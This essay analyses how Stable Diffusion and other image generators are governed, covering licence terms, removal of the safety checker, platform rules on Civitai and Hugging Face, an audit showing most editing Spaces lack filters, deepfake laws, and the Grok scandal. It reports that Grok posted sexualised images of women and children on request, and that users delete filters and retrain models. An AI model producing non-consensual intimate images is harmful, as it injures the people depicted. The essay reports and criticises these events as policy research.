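An attachment to CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022) lists the barred uses. Users may not break the law with the model, exploit or harm minors, spread false information in order to hurt someone, or defame or harass people. The list also covers medical advice and several kinds of automated decisions about people's rights. It does not mention nudity or pornography, so making nudes of an invented adult at home does not breach the licence where that is legal. Sending a fake nude of a classmate round the school probably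 does, because that is harassment. If the maker keeps the picture private, it is less clear whether the licence is breached, and the answer may depend on whether local law forbids making the picture.

The licence could have covered that case directly. The RAIL Initiative's *FAQ* explains that the version for Stable Diffusion left out two restrictions from the BigScience text. Restriction (e) required people to disclose that a text was machine-generated, which makes little sense for an image model, and restriction (g) barred impersonating others. The Stable Diffusion model card still described impersonation without consent as misuse, but the card is advice rather than a legal document like the licence.

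Anyone who shares the model or a retrained version must make the licence's restrictions "an enforceable provision" of the agreement with the next user, according to a clause quoted in Mitchell's *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023). According to SK Telecom's *CreativeML Open RAIL-M Guide*, someone who fine-tunes Stable Diffusion may release the result under a different licence, but the same prohibited uses apply to it. The generated images belong to the user and carry no such conditions.

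### Whether removing the safety checker breaches the licence

The Stable Diffusion licence does not seem to forbid removing the safety checker or safety guidance. It lets people modify the model and the code that runs it, and none of the uses it prohibits concerns filters. It has no rule against showing unfiltered results to the public, although the warning about the official option in Diffusers for disabling the checker suggested that this might be a breach. A public service without a filter would breach the licence only because of what happened on it, for instance if its operator failed to hold users to the licence's restrictions.

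One clause comes closer to protecting the safeguards by requiring users to make "reasonable efforts" to run the latest version of the model and reserving the licensor's right to restrict misuse remotely. On a strict reading, people who kept using version 1.4 after Stability AI released a model trained on filtered images were ignoring the duty to update. But that model, version 2.0, had its own licence and a different text encoder, so it is doubtful that it counts as an update of the same model. The right to restrict misuse remotely had no practical effect, because the released model ran without any connection to the licensor. A revised licence for later models, OpenRAIL++-M, dropped the duty to update.

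### Who can enforce the licence

The RAIL Initiative says that Stability AI and CompVis govern the licence. The preamble to the revised version, *CreativeML Open RAIL++-M License*, says the restrictions exist so that the licensor can act against misuse. To do so, the licensor would have to learn what somebody had made at home, identify that person and go to court in the right country. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects model weights. If it doesn't, the licence binds people only as a contract, and someone who got the file from a friend may never have agreed to it.

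Someone whose face appears in a fake nude is not a party to the model's licence, so they generally cannot enforce it, even if the maker has plainly broken its terms.

Mitchell, a lawyer who writes about software licences, wondered how far the licence was meant to express ethical concern and how far it was meant to help take action against unethical users. He thought the gaps in its terms might just be drafting quirks, but that the people who wrote it could have done more. The expression of concern had some value, since honest companies could see from it what the developers expected of them.

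A licence has more effect when a hosting platform enforces it. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that a co-founder of the platform took down a model that imitated the Chinese president's voice. He cited the terms of the software it was built on, which prohibited political uses, and Hugging Face's own rule against impersonation without consent. Similar models of Joe Biden stayed up. Because Hugging Face hosted the model, it could remove it without a court order or proof of harm, but it could also apply the rule to one politician and not the other.

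### Two platforms' rules

Hugging Face and Civitai both host retrained versions of Stable Diffusion, and their rules differ most on real people.

| Subject | Civitai | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | No depictions of any kind since May 2025 | No impersonation without consent |
| Sexual content | Allowed for fictional adults, apart from certain themes | Barred if made without explicit consent |
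| Minors | No sexual content | No nudity or sexual content |

Hugging Face's rule on real people takes consent into account, so it matches the harm more closely than Civitai's. It allows a model of an actor's face if the actor wants one, while Civitai's rule would remove it. Civitai's rule is cruder but much easier to apply, because a moderator can usually tell whether a model depicts a real person but hardly ever whether that person agreed. Some requesters on Civitai claimed to be the people in their pictures, or married to them, which shows how little moderators can rely on such claims.

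Civitai used to be less strict. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces 'Bounties' for Deepfakes of Real People* found that at least one of the site's early bounties was a request for a private person with no significant presence online.

### Pressure from payment companies

Civitai tightened its content rules within about a month in the spring of 2025, when card payment processors threatened its income. In April it banned content showing incest, self-harm and some fetishes. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that Civitai also stopped creators from earning money with the likenesses of real people and made such content harder to find.

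This did not satisfy the card processor. From 23 May users could no longer buy the site's virtual currency by card or start new memberships, as 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that week. On 22 May the site announced that it would remove every model and image of a real person. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) applies the rule to celebrities and private individuals, and to content of any rating, including fully clothed portraits. The company said specialist payment firms had made the change a condition of further talks and wanted it done within the week. It also mentioned new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

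Tensor.Art, another site for sharing models, followed with what it called a temporary restriction on pornographic and celebrity models. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* describes payment companies as having the final say over what people can easily publish. These companies got celebrity models removed, which two and a half years of criticism had failed to do, and no legislature or court was involved. They also made Civitai drop drawings of invented people in fetish scenes, which harm nobody in the picture. Anyone who welcomes the removal of celebrity models should probably be uneasy about how it happened.

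Uploaders had a short time before the ban removed their files, and users organised on Discord to save them. By July, more than 5,000 of the removed models were on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is about a seventh of the 34,439 celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai, so the ban made many of them harder to get. A separate tool let people search the archive for copies.

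That month, *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, found dozens of explicitly named LoRAs on Hugging Face for making pornographic pictures of actresses. One imitated an actress as a teenager and had been online for almost five months. Hugging Face's executives had earlier written in Teen Vogue that such deepfakes must end "for good". When Transformer sent the company a list of addresses, it removed only some of the models and did not ban the few accounts that had uploaded most of them. A spokeswoman said the team was always working to identify content that broke the rules and asked people to report it.

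Reporting works badly for LoRAs of real people because the person depicted rarely knows that the file exists, and the people who download it don't want to report it.

### The audit of Hugging Face's online tools

Hugging Face also runs models through Spaces, which are small web applications that members build and anyone can try in a browser, usually for free. Someone who wants to alter a photograph therefore doesn't need a graphics card or any knowledge of pipelines.

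In July 2026 AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates technology companies, published an audit of these tools, *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026). The audit reports three tests.

The researchers first collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of task, up to 100 for each, and had a language model read the source code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% checked the finished picture, and none checked the user's prompt or uploaded photograph. The few that did check typically used Stable Diffusion's safety checker, which had been released nearly four years earlier. The test covered only code written by a Space's author, so it could have missed filtering by an outside service that the Space used.

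In the second test, the team took the models behind the nine image-editing Spaces ranked highest in Hugging Face's search and asked each to show a woman topless. The request was stated plainly in six words, and the photograph was AI-generated so that no real person was involved. Seven of the nine models complied. Press reports generally described this as seven of nine *Spaces*, but the team tested the models, and a Space with a filter could still have refused. The first result suggests that few of the Spaces had a filter. Stan (2026) notes in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests.

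The third test measured demand. The team set up image-editing Spaces of their own which recorded what people asked for and always returned an error message. In a week they received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages, and another AI model sorted them, with people checking a sample. The percentages come from the report, and the approximate counts follow from them:

| Requests | Share | Approximate number |
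|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all | 789 |
| Undressing or sexualising the person in the photograph | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |
| Showing a recognisable public figure | 3.6% of all | 39 |

Women were the targets of 95% of the requests to undress or sexualise somebody. The non-sexual requests were for ordinary jobs such as removing a background or restoring an old picture.

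Bouchaud and Semenzin call 73% a lower bound, because their Spaces did not advertise sexual content and other Spaces do. That is a reasonable guess for Spaces that advertise it, but the figure could be too high for ordinary ones, because every visitor got an error. Someone who wanted a background removed could use one of many other tools, while someone seeking a fake nude may have reworded the request and tried again, and each rewording counted as another request. The team kept no account or device data, which protected users but means that nobody knows how many people wrote the 1,081 prompts. The team also could not tell how many of the people in the photographs were real. These uncertainties do little to improve the result, since even a handful of users seeking sexual images of children would be serious.

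Most of the tools in the audit run newer models built to edit an uploaded photograph from a typed instruction, which the 2022 release of Stable Diffusion did poorly. Unlike a downloaded copy of Stable Diffusion, the tools also run on a company's computers. Visitors can't edit the code of someone else's Space, so they couldn't remove a filter there, much as users couldn't remove OpenAI's filter from DALL-E 2. They could copy a public Space and delete the filter from the copy, but the copy would normally run on Hugging Face's servers too, where the company could shut it down.

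### Hugging Face's response

On 30 July, Senator Maggie Hassan sent Hugging Face's chief executive a letter, which the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress published. It cites press coverage in which the company acknowledged a "gap" in the use of safeguards by some developers of image-editing tools, said it was working on the problem, and said it could not technically filter prompts or scan results across the whole platform. Hassan asked whether the company had ever tried such filtering, what review a Space went through before it became public, and how a person shown in a fake picture could report the tool that made it. She asked for answers by 20 August.

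The technical claim has some plausibility. Hugging Face hosts about 1.5 million Spaces, each a program designed by its author. A Space can receive prompts and return pictures in any form, or send them to another company's servers, so the pictures don't all pass through a single point as they do on a service with one model and one interface.

Instead of scanning every picture, a host could test the tools that make them. On 5 August, an update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) described a prototype that tests whether a Space on Hugging Face will produce non-consensual intimate images. The team ran it on Hugging Face's Spaces and found some that would. A host could use something like it to find the worst tools, then suspend them or ask their developers to add a filter. Someone could still put up a new Space an hour later, but this would remove the ones that rank high in the platform's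 own search, which are the ones a casual user finds.

Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, reported that Sarah El Haïry, the French government's high commissioner for children, had referred the findings to the European Commission, the police unit for illegal online content and the media regulator. Hugging Face has since had similar trouble with language models. In November Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that the company had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks but still hosted many others with their safety training stripped out. He thought Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face made enforcement more pressing.

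### Counts of AI-made child abuse imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation, the British charity that helped Black Forest Labs clean its training data, publishes the best-known figures on AI-made sexual images of children. In autumn 2023, its analysts examined 11,108 AI-made images from one dark-web forum and judged 2,978 of them criminal under UK law. Since then, video has grown fastest. The foundation confirmed 3,440 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024, and put about two-thirds in the most severe legal category.

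These are counts of what analysts found, not estimates of how much exists. But a rise from 13 to 3,440 is far too large to come from better searching alone, and it coincided with rapid improvement in video generators.

In its 2023 report, the foundation warned that open models let offenders legally download everything they needed and then make as many pictures as they liked offline, where nobody could detect them. Its analysts later found people sharing models retrained on pictures of known victims, so that a child whose abuse had ended years ago appeared in new images. The counts do not show what share of the material came from open models, because a file seldom reveals its origin. They also leave out pictures that people make at home and never share.

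### What each law covers

Laws on these images first applied to people who share them, and have gradually extended to people who make them and those who supply the tools. Transformer reported in July 2025 that sharing such images was illegal in the United States and the United Kingdom, but that neither country had yet explicitly banned distributing tools to make them.

The main American law, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including AI-made fakes. Since May 2026, websites that carry users' content have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act does not forbid making a fake and keeping it, and it does not mention models. If a LoRA's page on Hugging Face displayed a fake nude as an example, the woman shown could demand the picture's removal, but the Act would not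 oblige the company to remove the LoRA. Older federal law covers realistic computer-made images of child sexual abuse.

In England and Wales, sharing a fake intimate image of an adult without their consent has been an offence since January 2024. Making one, or asking someone else to make one, has also been an offence since early 2026. A person who generates such an image at home with Stable Diffusion therefore commits a crime even if nobody else sees it, although the police can act only if they find out about it.

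The UK's Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, makes it an offence to make, possess or supply an image generator made or adapted for producing child abuse imagery. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The offence covers a LoRA trained on abuse pictures but not the ordinary Stable Diffusion weights, which the developers made for general use, even though they may be able to produce similar images. In January 2026 ministers said they would also ban apps that digitally undress adults.

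European Union Directive 2024/1385, from May 2024, requires member states to make it a crime to produce or alter sexual images of a person and then make them available to the public. The offence depends on publication, as it does under the Take It Down Act.

The other is an amendment to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. AlgorithmWatch's *Click, Strip, Repeat* traces it to the anger over Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. The amendment prohibits AI systems designed to create non-consensual intimate images, and systems that lack reasonable safeguards against producing them. It also covers child abuse imagery. The European Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June 2026, and the ban is due to take effect on 2 December. The Council, which represents the member states, had not yet formally adopted the amendment when AI Forensics published its audit in July.

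| Law | Image | Tool | Host | Developer of a general base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | Publishing | No | Must remove reported images | No |
| UK intimate-image offences | Sharing, making, requesting | No | Not directly | No |
| UK Crime and Policing Bill, abuse-image generators | Covered by older law | Making, possessing, supplying | Possibly, if it knows what it carries | No, unless made or adapted for abuse images |
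| EU Directive 2024/1385 | Making and then publishing | No | Not directly | No |
| EU ban on undressing systems | Making with a banned system | Yes | Unclear | Possibly, if safeguards are inadequate |

Stan argues that the EU ban will not reach the tools themselves, because it is about apps and the tools are hosted further upstream, on Hugging Face. This is partly right, since Spaces are often published by hobbyists who go by a username and may live anywhere, and it is uncertain whether the platform that runs a Space is responsible for it. But the ban's wording covers systems, not only apps, and a Space that undresses people in images is fairly clearly a system without reasonable safeguards. The AI Act's exemption for open-source software also does not extend to prohibited practices.

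The AI Act is harder to apply to the developer of an open-weight model. It distinguishes a system, which people can use, from the model inside it, and a file of weights alone may not count as a system. Stable Diffusion's 2022 release also included the sampling code and the safety checker, and together these look much more like a system. A regulator would then have to decide whether a filter that users can delete is a reasonable safeguard. A company could answer that the filter was on by default and that whoever removed it is to blame. The regulator could reply that people were publicly describing how to remove it within days, so any developer who now ships a similar filter knows that people will remove it. This reply seems stronger for a model released in 2026 than for one released in August 2022.

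### The Grok scandal

A model can be unsafe even when its developer hosts it. Elon Musk's company xAI runs its chatbot Grok on its own servers. In late December 2025, large numbers of users on X began replying to women's photographs with requests to put them in bikinis or transparent clothes, and Grok posted the results in public. A count over 24 hours in early January came to about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, equivalent to some 160,000 a day, and some of the people shown were children.

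Grok produced the pictures without anyone having removed a filter. Its operator controlled the weights, the sampling code, the prompts and the publication of the pictures, but still allowed requests that other large companies refused. Grok also reached people who would never have installed Stable Diffusion, and it published each picture to an audience that often included the woman depicted.

A host can change its model's restrictions after release. On 9 January X limited image generation through Grok's public replies to paying subscribers. The following week, according to the British online-safety charity SWGfL, it announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and that it would block such images where they are illegal. One change on the company's servers could in principle apply to every user the same day, whereas Stability AI had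 no way to change the copies of version 1.4 on people's computers.

After the changes were announced, verified users of X and people on Grok's separate website and app could still make such images. People were still using Grok to make sexual deepfakes in June 2026. SWGfL complained that victims had to rely on the goodwill of platforms.

Governments could put pressure on the company behind Grok, but with a downloaded model they can only investigate individual users, one case at a time. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok in January, and Malaysia and the Philippines restored access after the company promised or made changes. Regulators in Britain and Ireland opened investigations, French police searched X's offices in Paris, and several people sued.

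### The case for open release

In a written statement to the US House of Representatives in May 2023, Stability AI argued that open release lets developers use, adapt and build on a model freely, and that users can then reach it through a hosted application (Stability AI, 2023). Under that arrangement, hosts can add filters for the general public while specialists remain free to change the model. For example, radiologists retrained Stable Diffusion on chest X-rays, which no commercial service was likely to do for them.

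The amount of legitimate use matters considerably. About nine in ten of the Stable Diffusion variants that Hawkins and colleagues labelled had a stated purpose other than deepfakes or sexual content. People who run the model at home also keep their prompts private, and no company can withdraw the model, raise its price or change what it can generate.

Openness also made most of the criticism possible. Rando and colleagues could recover the checker's hidden phrases because they had the file, and AI Forensics could read the Spaces' code to establish that 97% of them had no visible filter. Outsiders studying Grok had to infer its safeguards from its output. Central control depends on the judgement of the people who hold it, since a platform that can delete a deepfake can also delete a song by an imitation Xi Jinping.

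However, the benefits go mainly to people who use the model, while the worst harm falls on people who have nothing to do with it. A schoolgirl whose classmate makes a fake nude of her gains little from cheaper medical research software. She also cannot opt out, which makes it hard to simply weigh the harm to her against many conveniences for others.

Some arguments for openness do not require the particular model that Stability AI released. Radiologists and illustrators need weights they can retrain, but few of them need weights trained on explicit photographs. Stricter filtering can make a model draw people badly, as it did in version 2.0, and it would not have stopped those who were willing to retrain the model. But a developer can accept that loss of quality and still publish the weights, so the case for open release is much weaker as a defence of leaving explicit images in the training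 data.
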